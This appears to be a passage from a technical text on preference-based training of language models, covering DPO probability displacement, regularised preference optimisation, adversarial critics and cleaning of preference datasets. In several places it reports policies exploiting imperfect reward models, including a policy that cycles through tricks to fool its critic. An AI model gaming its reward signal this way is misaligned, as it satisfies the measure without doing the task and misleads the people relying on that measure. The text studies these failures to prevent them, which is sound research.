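RCfD uses only the score of a demonstration. A model can also be trained to imitate the text of a good answer while it learns from preference pairs. The simplest way is to add a small SFT loss on the preferred answers to the DPO loss. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives this combination from a game between a policy and an adversarial reward model, and calls it regularised preference optimisation (RPO). DPO often makes the preferred answers less likely, and the SFT loss counteracts this.

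### Why preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on how much the probability of the preferred answer changes relative to that of the rejected one. If the preferred answer becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 100 times less likely, the loss still falls.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found such falls even when they trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The table shows the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs:

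| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

A shift from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but a shift from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer.

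This happens because a language model scores each token by multiplying a vector for that token by a vector for the text so far. Suppose each vector is a single number: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No", −1.5 for "Never" and h for the text. The score of "No" minus that of "Never" is then 0.5h, so training with DPO to prefer "No" raises h. This also raises the score of "Yes", which is h. As h goes from −1 to 1, "No" overtakes "Never", but its own probability falls from 36 to 11 per cent, while that of "Yes" rises from 5 to 82 per cent.

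For longer answers, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each answer. With s⁺ as the sum for the preferred answer and s⁻ as the sum for the rejected one, they measure similarity by

s⁺ · s⁻ − s⁺ · s⁺

The higher this number, the more the preferred answer tends to lose probability. This can make a model less safe. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to teach it to refuse unsafe requests instead lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

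*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that preferred answers also lose probability on held-out prompts. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that, because probabilities sum to one, answers outside the data must become more likely if both answers in a pair become less likely. This is one way DPO overoptimises.

A fall in an answer's probability is not always a fault. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a DPO step raises an answer's probability only if the answer wins more comparisons than the policy implies. An answer that wins 80 per cent of its comparisons will become less likely if the policy implies a win rate of 90 per cent. Even so, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looked for a remedy by studying replacements for the KL divergence that would keep DPO stable.

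### A game against the least favourable reward

Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only preference label is for a over b. DPO's loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability and a has any positive probability, so DPO may produce a policy that gives c half the time. The label is compatible with many rewards, including some that are highest for c.

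They therefore choose the policy that does best against the least favourable reward that still fits the labels:

maximise over π: the minimum over r of { η · [average r(policy's answer) − average r(baseline answer) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)] + loss(r) }

Here loss(r) is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the labels. An imaginary opponent picks r to make the policy look worse than a baseline, but is penalized if r contradicts the labels. The coefficient η sets the weight of the baseline comparison relative to the labels. The game needs a baseline because the labels give information only about differences between rewards. In the experiments, the preferred answers serve as the baseline.

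Suppose rewards in the example lie between 0 and R, and the baseline always gives a. If the policy always gives c, the opponent can set r(a) = R and r(b) = r(c) = 0, which fits the label as well as any reward can and puts the policy R points behind the baseline. A policy that always gives a earns the same as the baseline under every reward, so the opponent can't put it behind. If we ignore the KL term, the best policy therefore always gives a.

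The worst-case version of the χ² method also trains against an unfavourable reward, but it limits that reward using an assumed correlation between it and the proxy. RPO limits the reward using the preference labels instead, so the developer doesn't have to guess a correlation.

### How the game becomes an SFT loss

Training a policy and a hostile reward model against each other would be slow and unstable. Liu and colleagues show that the game reduces to a single loss in three steps:

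1. Let the opponent choose r first and the policy respond. Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, this does not change the solution.
2. For a fixed r, the policy faces the usual KL-penalised objective. Its solution is π_r = π₀ · e^(r/β) / Z, and the highest value it can reach is β · log Z. The opponent is left to minimise η · average of [β · log Z − r(baseline answer)] + loss(r).
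3. Express the reward through the policy, as DPO does: r = β · log(π_r/π₀) + β · log Z. The two log Z terms cancel, and the bracket becomes −β · log π_r(baseline answer) plus a constant.

The first part is now an SFT loss on the baseline answers, and loss(r) has become the DPO loss. With the preferred answers as the baseline, the loss for one preference pair is

RPO loss = −log σ(m) − η · β · log π(preferred)

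where m is the margin from the DPO loss. In the example, the second term is smallest when the policy always gives a, which rules out c.

The gradient shows how the added term counteracts the fall in the preferred answer's probability. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer with weight β · [σ(−m) + η] and lowers that of the rejected answer with weight β · σ(−m). In DPO, where η is zero, the two weights are equal, so lowering both log-probabilities by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. RPO penalises that change however wide the margin becomes. Changing β in DPO cannot add this penalty, because β affects only the size of each pair's update, not its direction.

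The resistance can still be too weak. In the example with "Yes", "No" and "Never", η would have to be about 0.5 to stop h from rising past zero. Liu and colleagues used 0.005, which would still let "Yes" get almost all the probability. A real model has far more dimensions in which to separate the answers, but Razin and colleagues also found that an SFT term has limits. In their refusal experiments, removing the most similar pairs worked better than adding an SFT term.

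### What the data have to cover

Liu and colleagues prove that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy π that the preference data cover. They measure coverage by

C = the largest value, over all possible r, of (average error of r when comparing π's answers with the baseline's) / (root-mean-square error of r on the pairs in the data)

C is large if a reward can be accurate on the labelled pairs and still badly overrate the baseline or underrate π. With N preference pairs, β = 1/√N and a suitable η, the trained policy's true reward falls short of π's by at most

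[√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · ι + 4 · KL(π ‖ π₀)] / (4√N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor ι grows slowly with the variety of possible rewards and with 1/δ. The guaranteed shortfall halves when the amount of data quadruples.

The data need to cover only the good policy used for comparison. Covering every exploit would be impossible in practice. A second result extends the guarantee to new prompts if none is much more common in use than in training.

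The assumptions are similar to those for χPO, so the proof doesn't cover a bias that all labellers share. The bound again grows exponentially with R. The first step of the derivation holds for simple families of rewards, such as linear ones, but a neural network may not meet its conditions. The proof also applies to the exact minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

### Results on chat models

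Liu and colleagues trained two chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. One was a version of Mistral, trained on preference data for about 60,000 prompts, and the other a version of Gemma, trained on a mixture of about 7,000 pairs. GPT-4 judged the results. AlpacaEval win rates are against a version of GPT-4 and include a correction for length:

| Model | Method | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Wins against DPO |
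|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | SFT only | 5.09 | 7.2% | 22.7% |
| Mistral | DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% | – |
| Mistral | RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% | 56.0% |
| Gemma | SFT only | 7.27 | 8.4% | 32.7% |
| Gemma | DPO | 7.69 | 15.4% | – |
| Gemma | RPO | 7.92 | 15.5% | 54.0% |

RPO did better in every comparison, but most of the improvement over SFT came from DPO. The direct comparisons used only 150 prompts per model, so their standard error is about 4 percentage points, and neither win rate is clearly above 50 per cent. Each method also had only one training run per model.

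The preferred answers kept a notably higher log-probability under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall in log-probability under DPO to overoptimisation, but such a fall can be harmless, as in the shift from "Yes" to "yes". They compared only finished models and did not track quality as training moved the model further from the reference policy, so these results don't show whether RPO prevents the rise and fall in quality found in other DPO experiments.

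### Choosing the weight and the examples

The three-answer prompt from earlier sections shows the effect of the imitation weight η. Suppose the labels compare only the weak and good answers, and 73 per cent favour the good one. At β = 0.5 and η = 0.005, the exact solution gives the good answer 83 per cent of the time, the weak one 17 per cent, and the exploit never. A policy trained against the faulty reward model with the same β gave the exploit 86 per cent of the time. In theory, any positive η removes the exploit, because any probability given to it is taken from the answers in the SFT term. A larger η also pulls the good answer's probability towards its 73 per cent share of the labels, and at η = 1 it has fallen to 77 per cent.

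The theory's formula for η depends on quantities that are unknown for a large network, so Liu and colleagues chose the value by comparing results on held-out data. In a separate test on school mathematics, science questions and programming, they averaged the SFT loss over tokens and gave it a weight of 0.2. RPO did as well as DPO or better. A weight that works for one version of the loss may be much too large or too small for another.

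The SFT term imitates the preferred answer in each pair, even when both answers are poor. If a confident bluff fooled the labellers, RPO would train the policy to bluff. Imitation can also hold back a policy that is already better than its examples, or teach it bad habits. In *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), SFT on correct final answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy in mathematics from 44.2 to 42.3 per cent, probably because it taught the model to answer without working through the problem.

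### Learning a reward from demonstrations

If we remove the labels from the game, the opponent still has something to do. It looks for a reward that places the baseline answers above the policy's. With human demonstrations as the baseline, this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, the approach that PARED also uses. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, applied it to language models at about the same time:

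maximise over r, minimise over π: average of [r(demonstration) − r(policy's answer)] / β + KL(π ‖ π₀)

If r can be any function, the same algebra as before shows that the solution is ordinary SFT. The method differs from SFT when r is restricted. Suppose that three answers are equally likely at first and that the only demonstration is one of them. SFT would raise its probability to 100 per cent. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the learned reward raises it to only 79 per cent at β = 0.5, so the policy keeps some probability on the other two answers.

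Li and colleagues tested two algorithms. The first trains a separate reward model. They planned to alternate between training the reward model and training the policy, but found that one round was enough to beat SFT with Pythia 1.4B and 10,000 demonstrations. The evidence is a little circular, because they used the same reward model to select the demonstrations and to score the results.

The second algorithm has no separate reward model. It uses a loss of the same form as DPO's, with each demonstration as the preferred answer and one of the policy's own answers as the rejected one. The policy generates new answers at the start of each round. With only one or two rounds, the algorithm is the same as self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), an earlier method.

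On a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT, the average over six standard benchmarks rose from 59.48 to 61.03 at the best of four settings. SPIN reached 61.02 and the other three settings did worse, so there was no clear benefit to generating answers more often. More tellingly, after SFT on preferred answers alone, a model gave the rejected answers in held-out pairs a higher probability than the preferred ones. Models trained with either of the new algorithms gave the preferred answers the higher probability, although they too were trained without rejected answers.

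### Training a critic alongside the policy

Cai and colleagues train the reward and the policy together throughout. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles:

1. As the policy, the model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
2. As the critic, it sees this answer next to an expert's, reasons about both, and either picks out the expert's answer or declares a tie.
3. The critic earns 1 for a correct choice and about 0.55 for a tie. The policy earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and 0.6 for a tie.
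4. GRPO updates the shared model on both tasks, with a very small KL penalty.

With a tie reward of 0.55, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55 per cent sure. Without this option, the critic could only guess when the policy was as good as the expert, and the policy's reward would be random.

They tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models. Countdown is a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24, with solutions by GPT-5 as demonstrations. DeepMath is a set of mathematics problems. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 judged how often the model's poem beat the original:

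| Task | Model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | RARO | RL with an automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

The DPO column shows the best result from three rounds of training, which treated the expert's answer as preferred to the policy's own, much as SPIN does. DPO never beat SFT in the table, and further rounds could make the model much worse. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average quality score for poems fell from 48.6 out of 100 after the first round to 10.3 after the second.

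RARO beat SFT for more than one reason. The demonstrations contained no reasoning, so SFT taught the model to answer immediately, while RARO let it reason first. On DeepMath, the expert's answer was simply the correct solution, so the critic was doing something close to checking against an answer key. Poetry is a better test of learning without a checker. RARO's gain over SFT was large there, although its poems still lost to the originals three times out of four.

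Cai and colleagues found that the policy also learned to exploit the critic, cycling through a fixed set of tricks and returning to old ones once the critic had forgotten them. They therefore drew half of the critic's training pairs from a store of all earlier answers. Without this store, training became unstable after about 300 steps and the critic ended up declaring ties. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath was 41.3 per cent with the store and 35.4 per cent without it, slightly below SFT's 35.7. Showing the critic one answer at a time lowered accuracy to 36.9 per cent, and removing its reasoning lowered it to 35.9.

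Training the critic made each RARO step 15 to 32 per cent slower than a step of reinforcement learning with a checker, and RARO also needed more steps. On poetry, the rewards of both roles and the quality of the poems kept oscillating, even with the store of old answers. For every method and task, Cai and colleagues kept the version of the model that scored best on held-out prompts. Choosing that version for poetry requires a judge that the policy has not been trained against.

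## Cleaning and curating preference pairs

An imitation term changes how a policy learns from preference pairs, but it leaves any mistaken labels in the data. Developers can also correct those labels, remove doubtful pairs or give them less weight.

### What random mistakes do to the scores

Suppose that 90 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that one in five labels are flipped at random. A then wins 0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 74 per cent of the labels. A still scores higher than B, but the gap between their fitted scores shrinks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap equals the log-odds of the preference, so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

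| True preference for A | True gap in scores | Share of labels for A with 20% flipped | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 64% | 0.57 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The noise compresses large gaps the most. Even if everybody preferred A, it would win only 80 per cent of the labels, which gives a gap of 1.39. Smaller gaps have the same effect as a larger β, so a policy trained on the noisy scores improves less under the same KL penalty. A developer who knew the error rate could undo the compression, since (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, but in practice nobody knows the rate, and it probably differs from prompt to prompt.

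These figures assume many labels for the same pair. With eleven labels, the majority would put A and B in the wrong order about 4 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for a single label. If a dataset has only one label per pair, the reward model has to average over similar pairs, which works only if there are enough of them.

### Answers that people rarely compare

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how one wrong label can mislead a reward model, using an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The 1,000 labels are enough to estimate the gap between the first two to within about 0.14. The single label has a 27 per cent chance of favouring the third answer. If it does, the Bradley–Terry loss on that label keeps falling as the third answer's score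 rises, so with enough training the score grows without limit, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the third answer.

A worse answer can win a comparison without any labelling mistake, because some people really do prefer it. Flipping a fifth of the labels raises its chance of winning from 27 to 36 per cent. Increasing the number of rarely compared answers has a larger effect. If ten poor answers are each compared once with the better answer, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96 per cent, even with no flipped labels.

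This helps explain why developers often train reward models for a single pass over the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that if all the scores start equal, one step of training on the whole dataset changes each score in proportion to the answer's wins minus its losses. The first answer would have about 462 more wins than losses, and the third can have at most one more. Stopping this early keeps answers that won a few comparisons by luck from getting high scores, but the gaps between scores no longer match people's preferences. The second answer, with about 462 more losses than wins, would score far below the third, although the two are equally good.

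### Replacing hard labels with estimates

Iterative data smoothing lets training continue for longer. Each label starts at 1 if the first answer in the pair won and at 0 if it lost. After every pass over the data, the training code moves the label towards the reward model's own prediction:

label ← (1 − w) · label + w · σ(r(first) − r(second))

Zhu and colleagues used w = 0.7 for language models. If the reward model gives the winner a 60 per cent chance, a label of 1 becomes 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72.

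The method depends on how quickly the scores change relative to the labels. When people have compared two answers 1,000 times, the scores move quickly, and the gap between them settles near its true value before the labels have changed much. When people have compared them once, the scores barely move and the prediction stays near 0.5. The label then falls from 1 to 0.65, 0.55 and 0.51 in three passes, so the score soon stops rising. In the example, the first answer ends with a score of about 0.5 and the second with about −0.5, while the third stays near 0.

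The final scores depend on how fast the labels change during training, as well as on the data. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, training can settle only when all answers have the same score, so it has to stop before then. Their proof assumes that both outcomes of a comparison share one label. If each comparison has its own label, as in their algorithm, training can settle at any scores, because it settles wherever predictions match the labels.

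They tested the method on Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, with labels from a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model. Ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while the smoothed ones kept improving. They then trained a 125-million-parameter policy with a very weak KL penalty. The policy's gold reward began to fall within a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward models, but kept rising with the smoothed ones.

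Smoothing treats a rare but correct label the same way as a rare mistake. "Rarely compared" also has no exact meaning in a neural network, because most answers appear only once and the network generalises from shared features. Zhu and colleagues leave open what happens when the labels are biased. A reward model that has learned a common bias would presumably pass that bias on to the new labels.

### Thirteen ways to clean a dataset

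Most cleaning happens before training. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 methods on four preference datasets, ranging from about 8,700 training pairs (HelpSteer2) to 160,800 (Anthropic-HH). The methods look for suspect pairs in different ways:

- **A language-model judge.** GPT-4o rates both answers from 1 to 10, and a pair is suspect if the rejected answer has the higher rating.
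- **Reward gaps.** Eight reward models, trained on the dataset itself with different random seeds, score both answers. The pairs in which the preferred answer has the smallest average lead, or the largest deficit, are suspect.
- **Voting.** Six public reward models vote on each pair. One version treats a pair as suspect if all six prefer the rejected answer, the other if more than half do.
- **Prompt tags.** A tagging model lists the topics and intentions in each prompt. The cleaned dataset keeps only 6,000 prompts, chosen either for having many tags or for covering different ones.
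- **Difficulty.** Llama3-8B measures how much the prompt helps to predict the answer. One version looks only at preferred answers, and another compares preferred with rejected ones.

Most methods have one version that removes suspect pairs and another that flips their labels. Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B on each cleaned dataset, first with SFT on the preferred answers and then with DPO. The table gives the average score of the trained policy's answers under URM, a reward model that took no part in the cleaning:

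| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
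| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Prompts with many tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Prompts with varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing pairs after a majority vote scored highest on all four datasets and was the only method to beat no cleaning on every one. Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the cleaned and uncleaned policies, but they count ties as successes, so two equally good policies would score above 50 per cent. Keeping the prompts with many tags did slightly better than majority voting by that measure on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF.

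Some of the differences are hard to attribute to label quality. The majority vote removes every pair that the unanimous vote removes, plus others. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF, filtering by unanimous vote cut the score by half, while filtering by majority vote raised it by a third. With the reward-gap method on the same dataset, the score was 6.00 with 10 per cent of pairs removed, 6.48 with 20 per cent and 5.88 with 30 per cent. Differences of half a point may therefore be due to chance.

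Removing pairs also shortens training. One pass over Anthropic-HH takes about 2,500 DPO updates, but one over 6,000 pairs takes about 94. DPO can overoptimise within a single pass, so part of the benefit of a smaller dataset may come from stopping earlier. Removing pairs at random would have tested this, but none of the 13 methods does so.

### Removing suspect pairs or flipping them

Five of the methods for finding suspect pairs have one version that removes the pairs and another that flips their labels, giving 20 comparisons across the four datasets. Removing beat flipping in 16 of them. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that had failed the majority vote and 50 that had passed. Many of the failed pairs had prompts that allow no good answer, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Flipping the labels on two generic answers doesn't help,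 and some of the original labels were correct.

They also suggest that voting beat a single judge because of pairs in which both answers are harmful. A judge forced to choose keeps about half of these pairs, they argue, while a committee splits its vote and is more likely to remove them. But the committee removes a pair only when at least four of its six models prefer the rejected answer. If the models voted at random, that would happen 34 per cent of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the judge. If the committee did remove more, its members must have tended to prefer the same answer.

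Whether flipping is worthwhile depends mainly on how often the filter is right. If 60 per cent of the suspect labels are wrong, flipping all of them leaves 40 per cent wrong. The flipped labels then favour the better answer only 60:40, which implies a gap of 0.41. If 92 per cent are wrong, the flipped labels imply a gap of 2.44. The 60 and 92 per cent figures come from tests with human judges in the next project, where flipping did help.

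### Skywork-Reward-V2

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Skywork AI cleaned preference data on a far larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million, and trained reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contain prompts or answers written by language models.

People took part only in the first stage, which covered fewer than a million pairs in eight rounds, starting from 80,000. Language models first described each pair, noting the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what a good answer needed, and how to judge it. Each round then went as follows:

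1. Annotators checked some of the pairs, along with their descriptions. They had to use a search engine for facts and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves.
2. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it on the human-checked pairs.
3. For each test pair, a search found similar unchecked pairs. It returned up to eight where the reward model had chosen the wrong answer, and fewer as its confidence in the right answer rose (four at 60 per cent, one at 95 per cent).
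4. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, after seeing similar pairs with human labels.

The second stage used no human labour. The team trained a "gold" reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. Unlike the gold models in earlier sections, this one helped to filter data, alongside the best reward model from the first stage. If the best model gave the labelled winner a chance of 50 per cent or less, language models labelled the pair again, with human-checked examples as a guide. A pair stayed in the data if its original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

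To test the filter, people judged random samples of the pairs it had kept and the pairs it had marked for flipping. The table shows how often they agreed with each decision:

| Reward models used as the filter | Pairs kept | Pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork models, combined | 71% | 60% |
| Best first-stage model | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best and gold models | 86% | 92% |

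About one kept label in seven therefore still differed from human judgement. Not all of these labels are mistakes. When people relabelled the human-checked pairs without help from language models, they reproduced only 81 per cent of the labels on objective questions and 76 per cent on subjective ones.

### Benchmark scores

A reward-model benchmark checks how often a model scores the better answer higher, usually in pairs and sometimes in larger sets. Liu and colleagues used seven of them:

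| Reward model | Parameters | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Average of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| V2, from Qwen3 | 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 70.9 |
| V2, from Qwen3 | 1.7B | 90.3 | 68.3 | 75.2 |
| V2, from Qwen3 | 8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 79.3 |
| V2, from Llama 3.1 | 8B | 96.4 | 84.1 | 85.8 |
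| V2, from Llama 3.1, with flipped pairs | 8B | 97.8 | 86.5 | 88.6 |

On average, the model with 1.7 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion. The training data do not fully explain the scores, though, because the two 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same 26 million pairs differ by 6.5 points. The last row shows the result of adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

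The team removed training pairs whose prompts overlapped with benchmark prompts, but the two datasets still overlap indirectly because language models produced many of the benchmark labels and related models labelled much of the training data. On the team's own held-out set of human judgements, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the human choice 81.2 per cent of the time, compared with 74.3 per cent for GPT-4o, so the improvement is more than agreement with other language models.

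### Separating quality from quantity

The ablations used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The team trained reward models at the start and after each of the eight rounds, and compared their average benchmark scores:

| Training data | Start | After round 1 | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without people | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered without people, plus flipped pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
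| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus flipped pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Adding more uncleaned data hardly helped. In the second stage, a model trained with 12 million additional uncleaned pairs scored no higher than the starting model. A model trained on all the public datasets scored 68.9, half a point below one trained on the best single dataset. Adding cleaned data did help, and scores rose through both stages. But a model trained on only 290,000 cleaned pairs, or 1.8 per cent of this version of the data, already outscored the best earlier open model.

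The flipped rows also help explain the conflict with the cleaning benchmark. Flipping added 4 points when the filter used human labels, but 0.3 points or less when it did not. In the human test, reward models like those in Yeh and Li's committee were right about only 60 per cent of the flips, so it makes sense that flipping usually did worse than removing in the cleaning benchmark.

Another ablation measured the effect of the human work in the first round. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points from 71.0. The gain was 1.1 points with the written descriptions and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and language models. The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points to begin with, so the 0.4-point gain may be chance. Language models that labelled pairs without human-checked examples added only 0.1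 points. The benefit seems to come from checking, since unaided annotators did little better than unaided language models.

### Does higher accuracy make optimisation safer?

These scores measure accuracy on existing pairs, and in the three-answer prompt a proxy that is nearly perfect by this test still leads to the exploit. Another reward model might confuse the weak and good answers on one prompt in ten but always rank the exploit last. It would be only about 90 per cent accurate, yet a policy that maximised its scores would have an average true reward of 0.9.

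Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with RewardBench, the oldest of the seven benchmarks. Among 31 open reward models, improvements from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably bring higher scores on the others. They then used four reward models to train two policies. The last two columns average four chat benchmarks:

| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of all seven | Llama-3.1-8B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
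|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, from Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, from Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

Two reward models with almost the same RewardBench score, 93.1 and 93.4, produced very different policies. The model that scored 93.1 left the Llama policy worse than before reinforcement learning. But the average over all seven benchmarks ranks the four reward models in the right order for both policies. Broad accuracy therefore seems to be a useful guide to the quality of the finished policy, though four reward models are a small sample. The comparison also favours the V2 models, because the training prompts came from the team's own pool of preference data.

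The results are weaker evidence about overoptimisation. The team scored only finished policies and did not track quality as the policies moved away from their starting point, so a better result could reflect a later peak, a higher peak or a faster rise. They also tested best-of-n sampling, where nearly all the V2 models kept choosing better answers as n grew. However, the benchmark has only 32 answers per prompt, which limits the KL divergence to about 2.5, while Gao and colleagues tested up to 10.

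Reward models with similar accuracy can also produce very different policies. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their experiment on Reddit summaries, smoothing made little difference to the reward model's accuracy, but the resulting policies still differed significantly in gold reward. Even the reward model that Zhang, Huo and colleagues attacked with gibberish was at the top of RewardBench 2. Cleaning can make the scores of familiar answers more reliable, but correcting the scores of answers that nobody has seen requires new data from the trained policy.

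### The cost of labelling

The Skywork project employed fewer than 20 annotators for about nine months. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, which comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs at a total cost of roughly $8,000 to $82,000, not counting the authors' unpaid labelling, the language models' fees or the training of the reward models.

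Liu and colleagues also propose a $50,000 budget for beating the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. Half would pay for 50,000 human labels, and half for 500,000 labels from language models and several million automatic checks. At their own prices, the 500,000 labels alone would cost $25,000 and each million checks another $10,000, so the plan would exceed its budget. It would still be cheap compared with labelling millions of pairs by hand.

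Filtering an existing dataset costs much less. According to Yeh and Li, having GPT-4o judge all of Anthropic-HH costs about $350, and voting takes less than six hours on four high-end GPUs. The reward-gap method takes up to 16 hours because it has to train eight models first.

### When disagreement is not a mistake

Filters that remove labels contradicting the usual preference can't separate mistakes from real differences of opinion. If 90 per cent of people prefer A and a fifth of the labels then flip at random, a perfect filter for the majority view would remove every label for B. A would win 100 per cent of the remaining labels instead of 90 per cent, and the fitted reward gap between A and B would have no upper limit. The filter would also remove every label for B if 30 per cent of people preferred it. The cleaned data would make the reward model too confident, and a policy trained with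 that model would be less likely to give B.

Both teams acknowledge some of this risk. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. The Skywork annotators followed written criteria for each pair instead of their own taste, started with objective and uncontroversial cases, and discarded pairs they could not decide. Liu and colleagues say this makes labels more consistent but may miss minority preferences. About a quarter of their pairs were subjective, and 6 per cent were highly controversial.

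Keeping every opinion in one dataset also has a drawback. In the team's early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of opposing preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. A single score per answer can't represent two groups who want different things. The team suggested separate reward models for different people or contexts, but did not build them.

### Filters with the same errors as the model

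A filter made of several reward models has the same weakness as an ensemble, since its members may share errors. In the Skywork test, the better of two earlier models was correct on 72 per cent of the pairs it kept and 61 per cent of those it flipped. Combining it with the other model gave 71 and 60 per cent, which was no improvement. Adding the gold model to the best first-stage model did help, probably because the gold model was trained only on human-checked labels.

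The danger is greatest when a filter is trained on the data it is supposed to clean. If most labels in a dataset favour longer answers regardless of quality, reward models trained on it will learn to do the same. The reward-gap method would then flag the labels that favour shorter answers, and removing them would strengthen the bias. Human-checked labels from outside the dataset can prevent this if the checkers do not share the bias.

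Similar overlaps affect the evidence for majority voting. Liu and colleagues list many leading open reward models that share base models or training data with the Skywork series. At least four of the six models in Yeh and Li's committee belong to that family, as does URM, the model that scored the trained policies. If the committee and URM share biases, the cleaning would look better than it is. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with OffsetBias, a reward model outside that list, and removing pairs after a majority vote again came first on all four datasets.

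## Bias that all the labels share

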